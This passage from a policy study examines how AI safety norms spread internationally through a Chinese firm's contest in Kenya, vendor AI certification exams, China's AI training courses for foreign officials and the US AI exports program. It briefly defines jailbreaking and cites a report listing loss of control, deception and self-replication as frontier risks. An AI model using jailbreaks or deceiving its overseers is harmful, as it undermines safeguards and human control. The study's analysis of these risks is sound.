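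The result was the Africa Tech Challenge. Colleges entered 29 teams in 2014, and AVIC chose 18 for the preliminary round and six for the final. After 23 days of training, three teams won contracts to make machine parts and three individuals won the chance to study in China. AVIC hired a Kenyan public relations firm and courted local journalists, whom Chinese companies had often preferred to avoid. Li kept selection based on merit but made sure at least one woman was among the candidates to study in China. The contest ran for three years, and in the third it included teams from Ghana, Uganda and Zambia.

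Wang interprets this as a Chinese company adopting norms of transparency, consultation and gender equality from Kenyans and from other foreign organisations, without instructions from Beijing. The Chinese government had guidelines on how companies should behave abroad, but most were voluntary. The importing country influenced the exporter, as at Loviisa, where Finnish buyers demanded a safer reactor than the Soviet Union was offering.

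The evidence for this case comes largely from Li himself, and AVIC had other reasons to act as it did. The public contest brought good publicity when the company wanted its loan, and Li may have disliked favouritism before he went to Kenya. Still, the company changed its practice, and headquarters praised the contest and gave Li an award for it. Wang expected other Chinese companies to copy such practices, perhaps at home as well as abroad, but had not yet shown that any had.

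## What AI vendors' certification exams teach about risk

Cisco's and Huawei's academies taught engineers to run network equipment, and nobody measured whether graduates' views on privacy or surveillance changed. AI vendors' exams deal with risk more openly, and the vendors publish exam blueprints that show which risks they expect a beginner to know about.

Five companies' entry-level exams are broadly comparable but suit different jobs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, designed its AI Practitioner exam for people who use AI systems but don't necessarily build them. It costs $100 and is offered in languages including Arabic, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Microsoft's AI-901 is for people starting a career in AI development. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Leader Certification exam guide* describes a test of business knowledge, with little on implementation. The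 chipmaker NVIDIA's exam is for junior developers who work with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Huawei's HCIA-AI exam, which costs $200, covers machine learning in general.

| Exam | Share of marks for responsible AI, security and governance | Risks named | Evaluation methods taught | When not to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Practitioner | Responsible AI 14%; security, compliance and governance 14% | Bias, false output, privacy, copyright claims, attacks on the model | Benchmarks, human ratings, text-similarity scores, comparisons between groups of people | When the cost outweighs the benefit or the task needs an exact result |
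| Microsoft AI-901 | No separate share; responsible AI is part of a 40–45% section on concepts | Unfairness, unreliability, poor privacy and security, exclusion | Testing an AI agent in Microsoft's own portal | Not listed |
| Google Cloud Generative AI Leader | No separate share; part of a section of about 15% that also covers business strategy | Bias, false output, privacy, attacks and misuse | Tracking performance and changes in data after launch | Not listed |
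| NVIDIA Generative AI LLM | Trustworthy AI 10%; no section on security | Bias, use of data without consent | Benchmarks, statistical comparison of models, tests of reliability | Not listed |
| Huawei Cloud HCIA-AI | No section | None | None named | Not listed |

The AWS figures come from version 1.4 of its guide. AWS has since revised the text, but CloudCertPrep, an unofficial practice site, still lists responsible AI as about 14% of the exam. In Microsoft's exam, responsible AI accounts for six of the fourteen skills in its section. That would be roughly 17–19% of the exam if every skill carried equal marks, but Microsoft doesn't say that they do.

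The four American companies largely agree about everyday risks. An engineer who studied for any of their exams would learn that a model can treat groups of people unfairly and that personal data needs protection. None of the five blueprints mentions frontier risk. OpenAI and Anthropic write about it at length, so an exam from either might cover it.

Leaving frontier risk out of a beginners' exam is defensible, because somebody who builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model has neither the access nor the expertise to check whether that model could help design a pathogen. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have separate policies on frontier risk for the models they develop. But a certified engineer may later advise a ministry on which models to buy, and she could easily mistake the exam's list of risks for a complete one.

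### What counts as an evaluation

The evaluation methods in the blueprints mostly measure whether a model does its job well. AWS names three scores, ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, that compare a model's text with a reference text, usually written by a person. ROUGE, for example, counts the words and phrases the two texts share. Because these scores measure only similarity, a harmful text such as a fraudulent email would score well if it closely resembled the reference.

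A misuse test counts how often a model complies with requests it should refuse. AWS comes closest to covering this when it lists jailbreaking (wording a request to get round a model's safety limits) among the risks of writing prompts, but it expects candidates to define the risk, not to try it out on a model. An official who had passed all five exams would have studied several ways to compare models, but would have had to learn elsewhere how to write a procurement rule on misuse testing.

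The AWS exam guide also says the target candidate does not have to develop governance frameworks or implement security protocols. Candidates do have to recognise compliance standards, including those set by the International Organization for Standardization, as well as System and Organization Controls (SOC), a type of audit report that American accountants devised. Exams like this might spread norms modestly, because an engineer who has to suggest conditions for a government contract will probably start with the standards she has heard of. The guide mentions "algorithm accountability laws" only in general terms, so a candidate in Kenya would have to study the country's 2019 data protection law separately.

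### Huawei's missing section

The current mark weights for Huawei's HCIA-AI exam include no heading on ethics, safety or governance, but the exam may still touch on them. The *HCIA-AI V3.0 Exam Outline* (2020), which the University of Nairobi put on its website, lists "AI Disputes" as one of five topics in an introductory section worth 10% of the marks, or about 2% for each topic if the five counted equally. The introductory section is still worth 10% and may still include the topic.

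The exams in the table date from different periods, so they are a poor basis for comparing Chinese and American attitudes to risk. Huawei's exam weights have barely changed since December 2020, two years before ChatGPT made false output and jailbreaking familiar problems. The AWS, Google and NVIDIA exams were written for generative AI, and Microsoft's list of skills dates from April 2026. A fair comparison would need American exams from 2020 or a recent Huawei exam on generative AI. Huawei Cloud's newer certificate for developers includes a lesson on testing AI applications, which apparently lasts 16 minutes, compared with 72 for one on using image generators to make branded posters.

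Huawei's exam also gives less weight to the company's own products than Google's or Microsoft's does. Huawei's software, chips and cloud services account for 15% of the marks. Google gives about 35% of its exam to its own products, and Microsoft gives 55–60% to building applications on its Foundry platform. Another 18% of Huawei's exam covers mainstream development frameworks, and in the 2020 outline that section was mostly about TensorFlow, which Google created. At least some engineers who trained with Huawei therefore learned partly on an American tool, and may have picked up norms from it, for example through its default settings.

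### Passing without the safety questions

Suppose an exam has 100 marks, including 14 for responsible AI and 14 for security and governance, and the pass mark is 70 with no minimum for any subject. A candidate who scores nothing on one of these two subjects can still pass by getting 70 of the other 86 marks, or about 81%. If she scores nothing on both, she needs 70 of the remaining 72 marks, or about 97%, so she is unlikely to pass.

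The AWS exam has those weights, and AWS confirms that candidates need only pass the exam as a whole, with no minimum score in any section. AWS calls this a compensatory model. Responsible AI accounts for about seven of the fifty questions that count towards the result.

AWS reports scores from 100 to 1,000 and requires 700 to pass, which is not the same as answering 70% of the questions correctly. If scores rose evenly from 100 for no correct answers to 1,000 for fifty, a candidate would need to get two-thirds of the questions right, and one who knew nothing about responsible AI would need about 78% on the rest. AWS adjusts scores for the difficulty of each version of the exam and doesn't publish the conversion, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

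She would also probably get some marks by guessing, because AWS doesn't penalise wrong answers and its standard questions have four options. Someone who guessed at seven such questions would get one or two right on average, and would get all of them wrong only about 13% of the time. But if she knew nothing about risk, she would lose marks in other sections of the exam, which also cover false output and jailbreaking.

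Few real candidates will know nothing about a subject they can revise in a weekend. The calculation matters more to employers and ministries that rely on the certificate. An AWS certificate shows that its holder knows enough about AI overall, but not that she knows anything about responsible AI. AWS could change that by requiring a minimum score in the responsible AI section. The other companies' pass rules are hard to compare. Microsoft also requires 700, and Huawei Cloud requires 600 out of 1,000.

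### Safety as a set of products

Much of what the exams teach about responsible AI is which product to use. NVIDIA expects candidates to describe how its own and other technologies can make AI more trustworthy. Google Cloud expects them to know the benefits of its Secure AI Framework. The AWS exam guide names several tools, and students preparing for the exam practise matching them to problems. ExamLab, an unofficial revision site, pairs fairness with SageMaker Clarify and a fall in accuracy with SageMaker Model Monitor. When a model that approves insurance claims gives a low-confidence answer, the site's solution is Amazon A2I, which passes the case to a person.

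That last answer is sensible but incomplete, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, particularly about people who were rare in its training data, and nobody would review those cases. A student who has memorised the answer may come to think that human oversight starts only when a score falls below a threshold.

Three kinds of tool recur in this teaching. A content filter checks what users type and what the model replies, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. A model card records what a model is for, what data went into it and how it performed in tests. An evaluation dashboard displays measurements such as accuracy, often while the system is in use. Each turns a vague duty into a task an engineer can finish. That makes the tools useful, and it can also make them the definition of "safe" at work.

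A ministry could launch a chatbot to tell people whether they qualify for a disability benefit. Its engineer could follow the training by switching on the content filter, filling in the model card and setting up a dashboard, which shows 95% accuracy. Most of the errors could still affect applicants who write in a minority language, with the chatbot politely but wrongly telling them that they don't qualify. The filter wouldn't block these replies because they contain no abuse or threats, and the dashboard would reveal the problem only if somebody had set it to report accuracy by language.

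The AWS guide does teach methods that could catch this error, including human audits and subgroup analysis, which measures results separately for different groups. The tools also have a strong practical advantage, since even a mediocre filter that thousands of engineers leave switched on may prevent more harm than a better principle they never apply.

Problems arise when people assume that a tool covers the whole risk. AWS's *Responsible AI* says that its filter, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, blocks up to 88% of harmful content. Even at 88%, 12 of every 100 harmful messages get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the messages contain and who reads them, so a children's tutoring service should probably judge this differently from a bank. If a government wrote "must have a content filter" into its procurement rules, it would turn a product feature into a national standard without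 anyone deciding what failure rate is acceptable.

### When the right answer is no AI

Only the AWS guide requires candidates to decide when AI is inappropriate, either because the costs may exceed the benefits or because the task may need a specific outcome rather than a prediction. Crucial Exams' *AWS Certified AI Practitioner AIF-C01 Practice Question* illustrates the second reason with the calculation of quarterly sales tax. Ordinary software can apply the tax rules and get the exact figure every time, so machine learning would only add a chance of error. Crucial Exams is not connected to AWS, but the question fits the guide closely.

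This is a useful norm about deployment, and it would stop a tax office from replacing a reliable formula with a chatbot. But both grounds concern whether AI is the right tool for the customer, and neither rules out a system that works well and saves money but harms someone else. A government's use of face recognition to identify protesters from video would pass both tests, because it is a prediction task and may be cheaper than paying officers to watch the footage.

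AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025), part of its terms for customers, forbids them to use its AI services for intentional deception or to violate people's privacy rights, including through unlawful tracking. The exam guide never mentions this policy. The policy also bans tracking only if it is unlawful, which could leave much of the decision to the government that writes the law.

A newer AWS certificate, AI Business Strategist, goes further. One of its sample problems describes a $2 million AI project and asks whether the investment is sound, premature or missing something it needs to succeed. The exam also has a section on governance, which AWS justifies in commercial terms, warning that organisations without governance stall when they run into legal or reputational problems. The certificate is for people who decide which AI projects to fund, and AWS says the exam doesn't test knowledge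 of its AI services. Engineers who take only the AI Practitioner exam learn narrower grounds for doubting a project, though they may be the first to see it going wrong.

### Does ethics teaching change decisions?

Even a well-designed exam would matter little if candidates learned the answers and then worked as before. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a related question, whether a code of ethics changes the decisions software developers make. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories, each ending in an ethical decision about software. They told some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and found no observable difference between their decisions and those of a control group.

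This result is discouraging for vendor exams, which also rely heavily on written principles. But participants only read a code, which takes minutes, while a candidate may spend weeks preparing for an exam. Some participants may already have agreed with the code and learned nothing from it. With 168 people, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. The decisions were imaginary, but that probably makes the result worse for the code, since doing the right thing in a story requires no sacrifice.

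Longer teaching can change what people do, at least on some subjects. In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it in small groups for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article about charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

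The study also included campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had discussed meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group. This measure is unusually good because it records what students bought, not how they answered a questionnaire. But it is easy to act on a new belief at lunch. A student can order the vegetable curry without anyone's approval, whereas an engineer who wants to delay a launch has to persuade other people and may risk her job.

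The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that discussion works and reading doesn't, but they do suggest that researchers should test exam preparation with a real task. A vendor could award places on a free course by lottery. Some months later, researchers could pay both the winners and the losers to build a small chatbot from a set of customer records that included medical details the chatbot didn't need. They could then count how many engineers removed or questioned the details. A vendor could easily run such a trial, and might learn that its responsible AI section needed rewriting.

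### Teachers, memory and employers

An exam blueprint gives a teacher a minimum to cover. AWS says its guide is not a complete list of the exam's content, and Huawei warns that its exam may include related material. One instructor might spend an afternoon on "AI Disputes" with examples from the students' own country, while another reads out the slide. The blueprint is the same for both, so researchers studying academies would need to record lessons or at least interview students.

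It is also unknown how much certificate holders remember about risk. The AWS and Huawei certificates last three years and NVIDIA's lasts two. Holders of the AWS certificate can renew it by passing the latest version of the exam or a more advanced one, so some will see new material on risk. Others may have learned mainly to recognise the questions. CloudCertPrep offers its whole question bank for free, and a candidate could go through it several times without discussing why an answer is right.

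Vendors can change their exams quickly. Microsoft updates the English version first and most translations about eight weeks later. If it added misuse testing, candidates in many countries would be studying the subject within months, whereas Peru's earthquake engineers took decades to influence a building code. But certified engineers would apply the new topic only if somebody at work wanted them to. They have more reason to remember the chapter on risk if an employer asks about it at the interview than if they are hired to build chatbots as fast as possible. Nobody seems to have compared engineers hired in these two ways.

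## China's AI courses for developing countries

China's government and its partners invite groups of foreign officials and engineers to AI courses, choose the lecturers and arrange company visits. By contrast, most people who take a vendor's exam choose it themselves and pay the fee. The Chinese courses last from a day to about two weeks, which is too short to teach anyone to test a model properly but long enough to give an official an idea of which AI risks deserve a government's attention.

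### From a UN resolution to 5,000 places

The programme goes back to July 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity building that China had promoted. No country opposed it. The resolution encourages cooperation through training, technical and financial help, and joint research, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). In September 2024 China followed it with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan covering infrastructure, industry, training, data and "security governance", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The foreign ministry also promised ten AI seminars by the end of 2025, with priority for developing countries, the news site NetEase reported.

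China and Zambia then founded a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, made up of UN member states. By May 2026 the group had held three workshops in China and four open meetings for nearly 200 representatives in all, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). Three workshops are well short of the ten seminars China promised, but other Chinese bodies also ran AI courses, so whether China kept its promise depends on which courses count.

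Later promises were much larger. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, that China would offer 200 training programmes in AI and the digital economy over five years, according to Emirates7. A year later, President Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 "opportunities" in AI training over the next five years in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese text uses the word *ming'e*, meaning places, so the 5,000 refers to people rather than to courses, as Li's 200 did.

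Xi may have been restating Li's promise of 200 courses when he promised 5,000 places, since the two figures match if each course takes 25 people. That was by far the most common group size in the courses that China's commerce ministry ran for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022. But Xi did not mention the 200 courses, his five years start a year after Li's, and Li's courses cover the digital economy as well as AI. Until China explains how the figures relate, adding them together risks counting the same places twice.

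Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. The commerce ministry alone taught about ten times as many people a year during the pandemic, on subjects from ports to beekeeping, and Huawei claims far more students at its academies. A thousand places a year would still be a big increase for AI courses aimed at governments, whose participants may include the person who drafts a country's national strategy.

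Alongside the training Xi pledged, China will develop centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, and bring an AI weather-warning system into use in 30 countries. This other help will make the effect of the training harder to isolate, as with Japan's earthquake courses.

### Who attends

Participants range from senior officials on short study tours to engineers who spend two weeks in lectures.

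| Course | Organisers | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop at Tsinghua University, Beijing, May 2025 | Foreign ministry | Representatives of nearly 40 countries and regional organisations | Not in the ministry's notice |
| AI governance course, Shanghai, June 2025 | World Internet Conference academy and GSMA | Officials from nine countries | One day |
| Workshop at East China Normal University, Shanghai, October 2025 | Foreign ministry | Officials from more than 20 countries | Not in the ministry's notice |
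| AI and cybersecurity course, Hong Kong, April 2026 | World Internet Conference academy and a local cybersecurity association | Officials and technical experts from 16 countries and regions | Three days |
| Technical course, Shanghai, April 2026 | Science ministry | 21 people from 12 countries | 15 days |
| Governance workshop, Hangzhou, May 2026 | UN and Chinese government | About 20 senior officials, by invitation | Five-day study tour |

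The Chinese foreign ministry's workshops are partly diplomatic events. A vice foreign minister opened the Tsinghua workshop, and the university's Communist Party secretary and a vice-mayor of Beijing also spoke, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025). *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) names only one of the lecturers, the engineer Wang Jian.

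The World Internet Conference is an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. Its founders include Alibaba, Tencent, two Chinese internet agencies and GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. It has run training for governments in developing countries since 2024, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), and in April 2026 it renamed its school the Digital & AI Academy. Attendance extends beyond China's friends and poor countries. China Daily (2025) reported that officials from India, Singapore and the United Kingdom joined a one-day course in Shanghai.

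The longest course was also the most technical. China's science ministry hosted it. The organiser was the China Internet Network Information Center, one of the two agencies that helped found the World Internet Conference. The 21 participants came from countries including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda. The course was about as long and as large as the commerce ministry's older courses usually are.

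China Daily describes a five-day course for working engineers in Kenya. An official of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations presented the course as a way of carrying out the UN resolution. The federation wants to train more than 100,000 African engineers in ten years. Because the federation is an international body, its course is not a Chinese state programme, but the course suggests that a resolution China promoted can lead others to set up training.

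### Inside the lecture room

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance has published an unusually full account of the technical course. CGAIG (2026) names 17 of the 18 lecturers and describes what each covered.

Eight of the 17 instructors taught applications of AI, including steelmaking, health care, seismic exploration and smartphones. They included staff from the phone maker OPPO, from ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and from the model developer MiniMax. Five covered strategy and theory, including an associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism, who related recent advances in AI to China's model of government. One explained Chinese work on AI standards, and another discussed how China balances development and security.

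Only two lecturers spoke under the heading "AI safety and governance". Ma Liang of Peking University discussed the "intelligent transformation of public governance", which concerns how governments use AI. Wu Lin of Midu Technology discussed managing information in the AI era, which could range from filing documents to monitoring online posts. Neither lecture's description suggests that participants learned how to test a model or when to withhold one from release.

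Participants also visited the university, the financial technology company Ant Group and ZKH, an industrial supplier. Such visits could pass on norms, much as the Tunisian officers trained in the United States picked them up by watching how Americans behaved. A visitor to Ant Group sees a successful company using AI every day, but would have to go elsewhere, perhaps to a laboratory that tries to make models misbehave, to see engineers find a reason not to release a model.

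The World Internet Conference's course in Hong Kong gave more time to security. Zhu Xiaodong, from a counter-drone company, covered drone detection and data security and proposed "using AI to counter AI". John Higgins, co-lead of the conference's AI standards work, argued for development based on standards. Wang Wei, chief operating officer of the social network Weibo, called for stronger institutions and more training. Participants agreed that AI brings risks such as algorithmic bias. An official from Cambodia's telecommunications ministry said the course helps countries build trustworthy governance.

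The one-day course in Shanghai gives Chinese rules a more direct route to other countries. Experts from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the drafting of China's regulations on generative AI, wrote the course with GSMA. Participants asked about data security, ethics and how to balance innovation with regulation. An official who had to draft a rule soon afterwards could have written to people with experience of drafting such rules.

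The Hangzhou workshop was part of a project by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs in partnership with the Chinese government. Officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific were to compare regulatory frameworks, meet the bodies that coordinate AI policy and study how China uses AI to reduce poverty and support small businesses, according to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*. The UN added its own survey of digital government and data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, so China was not the only source of material.

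Frontier risk does not appear in the published accounts of any of these courses. At a training programme for Southeast Asian countries in Kuala Lumpur in January 2026, more than 100 representatives discussed frontier technologies and "security challenges", according to Xinhua's *China-ASEAN experts discuss frontier AI development, governance* (2026). But the challenges that one speaker listed were ethics, cybersecurity, standards and public trust. These accounts are organisers' summaries, so a lecturer may well have spent an hour on loss of control without anyone reporting it. Organisers tend to report what they consider important, though, so the subject was probably not prominent.

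### Open models and sovereignty

Chinese officials mostly present open models, which anyone can download and adapt, as a benefit to poorer countries. At the UN in May 2026, the vice-minister of science, Chen Jiachang, said Chinese open-source communities had produced more than 170,000 models and supported over 20 million developers. In his message to the Hangzhou workshop (*Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*), UN Under-Secretary-General Li Junhua listed access to open models among the things UN members had asked for.

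A government that runs an open model on its own computers does not need the developer's permission and can keep its citizens' data in the country. It also takes over some of the developer's responsibilities. If ministry engineers retrain the model on local documents and accidentally weaken its safeguards, the developer may never know. A course that promotes open models would therefore be a good place to teach engineers how to test them.

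In July 2026, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). This is attractive to a country that buys from both China and the United States. But a ministry that is free to choose between two models still needs somebody who can tell which is safer. Finland, for example, could insist on a safer Soviet reactor because its engineers understood what was wrong with the standard one.

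### What Chinese experts write about frontier risk

The courses have this gap even though China is interested in AI safety. In his speech announcing the 5,000 places, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also said AI must always remain under human control and urged countries to keep improving measures against loss of control.

Chinese authorities have also issued narrower rules on labelling AI-generated content (March 2025) and on services that imitate human interaction (April 2026), as well as guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision (May 2026). A second edition of the national AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2025. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists the framework among a series of Chinese documents that offer guidelines against loss of control.

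The World Internet Conference, which runs the academy, also published that report. Its next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), goes further. Under "catastrophic and existential risks" it lists loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set limits in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. It suggests releasing open models in phases, according to what they can do and how people might misuse them. Higgins and Wang Wei, who taught in Hong Kong, contributed to the report, so the academy already has lecturers who know the argument.

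The Tsinghua workshop could also have drawn on such expertise. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the university as the centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Experts worried about catastrophic risk launched the association in February 2025. Several of its member institutions test models, and some have examined whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals. The association itself mainly represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes.

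Most participants come from countries that do not build frontier models, which is one reason to leave frontier risk out of the courses. Someone who has to write a first national AI strategy may have more use for a lesson on data protection. Vendors could defend their beginners' exams in the same way. The organisers may also leave out frontier risk because they want participants to adopt AI and would rather not dwell on catastrophe. Singer and colleagues found a similar tension within China, where economic growth takes priority over safety.

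Concern about frontier AI risk reached Chinese policymakers by another route. According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Some prominent Chinese figures later signed an international statement on extinction risk and attended the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, which made the subject respectable in Beijing. Experts with government connections then built the association. This resembles Haas's account of an epistemic community, since the people involved were established specialists who met foreign colleagues over several years. An official who spends three days in Hong Kong is much less likely to form such ties, unless the organisers keep in touch.

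### Scoring countries on the training they give

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also assess how prepared 24 countries are for frontier risk, using public information through August 2026. They answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and use the answers to place it in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, on each of 22 indicators. One question is whether the government hosts, carries out or funds AI training for other countries that includes governance, safety or ethics.

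A country can reach either of the top two tiers for capacity building only if the answer is yes and it also trains people at home and publishes guidance and tools. About nine of the 24 countries appear to have done this, judging from the percentages in the report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh give no overall score to China, the United States or any other country, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

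The question is a poor measure of whether safety norms spread, because a country can answer yes no matter what it taught. The science ministry's course would presumably qualify because it had a part called "AI safety and governance", even though its two lectures were about public administration and information management. A course spent entirely on finding dangerous capabilities would count the same. Elsewhere, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a better way to test capacity building, which is to check whether people go on to use, maintain and update the tools they receive.

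The index could help researchers study the courses if it is repeated every year, as planned. Indonesia, Ethiopia, Thailand and Turkey are all in the sample and have sent people to the courses. Researchers could see whether such countries later start to require safety assessments before deployment, and compare them with similar countries that sent nobody.

### Earlier courses for foreign officials

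China has trained foreign officials in subjects other than AI for decades. The best evidence of what these courses teach comes from the Atlantic Council's 2024 study *A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, by Niva Yau. She obtained 1,691 Chinese commerce ministry files describing 795 courses from 2021 and 2022, which 21,123 people attended online.

Yau classed about 25% of the courses as clearly authoritarian because they included explicit lessons on practices such as state control of the media. She classed another 10% as potentially authoritarian, for example because they covered technology that a government could use for surveillance. She also found political content in courses on unrelated subjects. A seminar on port management had fifteen topics, and in seminars like it, at least two or three topics covered subjects such as China's economic reforms or its handling of COVID-19.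 The lecture from the School of Marxism in the 2026 AI course fits this pattern.

Her percentages depend on categories she devised, and the files contain outlines rather than lectures. To show what participants might have heard, she quotes a 2017 online talk in which one of the port instructors praised one-party rule, but he may not have said the same to the visitors. The courses she studied also came before ChatGPT made AI a priority for most governments, so the AI courses could differ in content.

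The selection of participants is a bigger obstacle to measuring any effect. According to the files, a Chinese embassy learns of a course about three months ahead and then chooses whom to invite. Unlike the home governments that nominate Japan's earthquake trainees, an embassy has reason to favour people who already get on well with China. It is unclear whether embassies also choose participants for the AI courses.

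Most courses also required participants to write a report beforehand on developments in their country, its cooperation with other countries and its possible cooperation with China. Yau regards these reports as useful intelligence for Beijing. They would also help researchers, because they show how officials described their country's policy before the training, but only the Chinese government has the full set.

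### Demand and diplomatic support

The organisers argue that they are meeting a need others have neglected, and the need, at least, is real. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that most developing countries lack the capabilities to build or govern AI and risk depending on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. Li Junhua told the Hangzhou participants that very few countries have rules for the responsible use of AI in public administration. A free week of training in Hangzhou may be very useful to an official with no budget for foreign consultants, whatever China hopes to gain from it.

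Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, has praised China's leading role and said that capacity building should be a partnership rather than a transfer. He co-chairs the Group of Friends, so he is not an independent judge. CGTN's *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026) reported that Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, told a forum in Shanghai that poorer countries must not simply receive standards set without them. Her objection would apply equally to Chinese and American standards.

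Critics see the courses as a way to win support for China's positions, and Chinese officials have sometimes linked the two themselves. When Ma Zhaoxu opened the Tsinghua workshop, he thanked the countries present for helping to pass the UN resolution and noted that many belonged to the Group of Friends (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu*). In the speech announcing the 5,000 places, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, a phrase aimed at policies like American export controls. The day before, 29 countries had signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body proposed by China. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group said in KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* that Beijing sees a chance to look like the more stable partner while American controls on Anthropic's models cause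 uncertainty.

Participating countries may support China's positions for reasons other than the courses, however. China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, and small countries have their own reason to agree, because each has a seat there. Many participants probably held the South Centre's view that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone" before they took the courses. China may also invite countries that already support it. The 2024 resolution passed without a vote, so it can't show whether the courses affected countries' support.

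A fair test would compare countries that sent officials with similar countries that did not, to see whether the first group was more likely to join the new organisation. That would require full lists of participants, but the foreign ministry gave only the number of countries for its Beijing and Shanghai workshops.

### After the courses

No published evidence shows that any participant in these AI courses changed a national policy because of what they learned. Nobody appears to have surveyed participants before and after the courses, or tracked what they did once they returned home. Organisers report that participants valued the training and want further cooperation, but this is weak evidence because guests usually say such things to their hosts. Yau did not examine whether the older courses worked either, and she called for research on this before other governments put much effort into countering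 them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's training of foreign police one of the most measurable results of Xi's Global Security Initiative, but the available measure is mainly the number of officers trained.

Evidence is lacking partly because the courses are so recent. The earliest one in the table was in May 2025, and Kuroiwa's influence on Peru's building code took decades to appear. An effect on AI rules could appear within a few years, because many governments are writing their first AI rules now and these may change faster than building codes.

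If a country required labels on AI-generated content, that would be weak evidence of Chinese influence, because the European Union requires them too. Wording that closely followed China's 2026 rules on services that imitate human interaction would be stronger evidence, especially if the official who drafted it had attended a course written by the agency responsible for those rules. Yau recommends that governments debrief every official who returns from China about what the hosts taught. A ministry that also asked its officials for their views before they left would have better data than anyone has now.

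## American AI exports, the Tech Corps and company training deals

The United States concentrates on selling AI systems abroad and plans to send volunteers to help the buyers use them, whereas China brings foreign officials to the country for lectures. American officials also want buyers to adopt American norms along with the technology. President Trump's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) called for the worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, "standards, and governance models". The order created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs.

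### What the program offers

The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything from chips to the software a nurse or tax official would use. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers: hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health care and farming.

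Consortia of companies could apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026. Each had to be able to supply all five layers, though a customer may buy only some of them. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must usually own at least 51% of the company behind the model. The department can make an exception for a foreign "national champion" in its own country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the model in a package for France.

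Successful consortia are added to a list that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. They may also get faster reviews of their export licences, referrals for federal finance and introductions to foreign officials. The department does not promise that they will get a licence or find a customer.

The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). GPPi notes that officials said this exceeded expectations, while former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then the scheme was called the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the department's new term for AI. The business-software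 company Salesforce leads one consortium, which offers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A second round, due to open on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

No sale from the menu appears to be public yet. The department made the largest recent deal a week after it named the consortia, agreeing to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Two-thirds of the chips are for data centres that American companies will run there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) doesn't mention the exports program, so the deal is poor evidence that the program is working.

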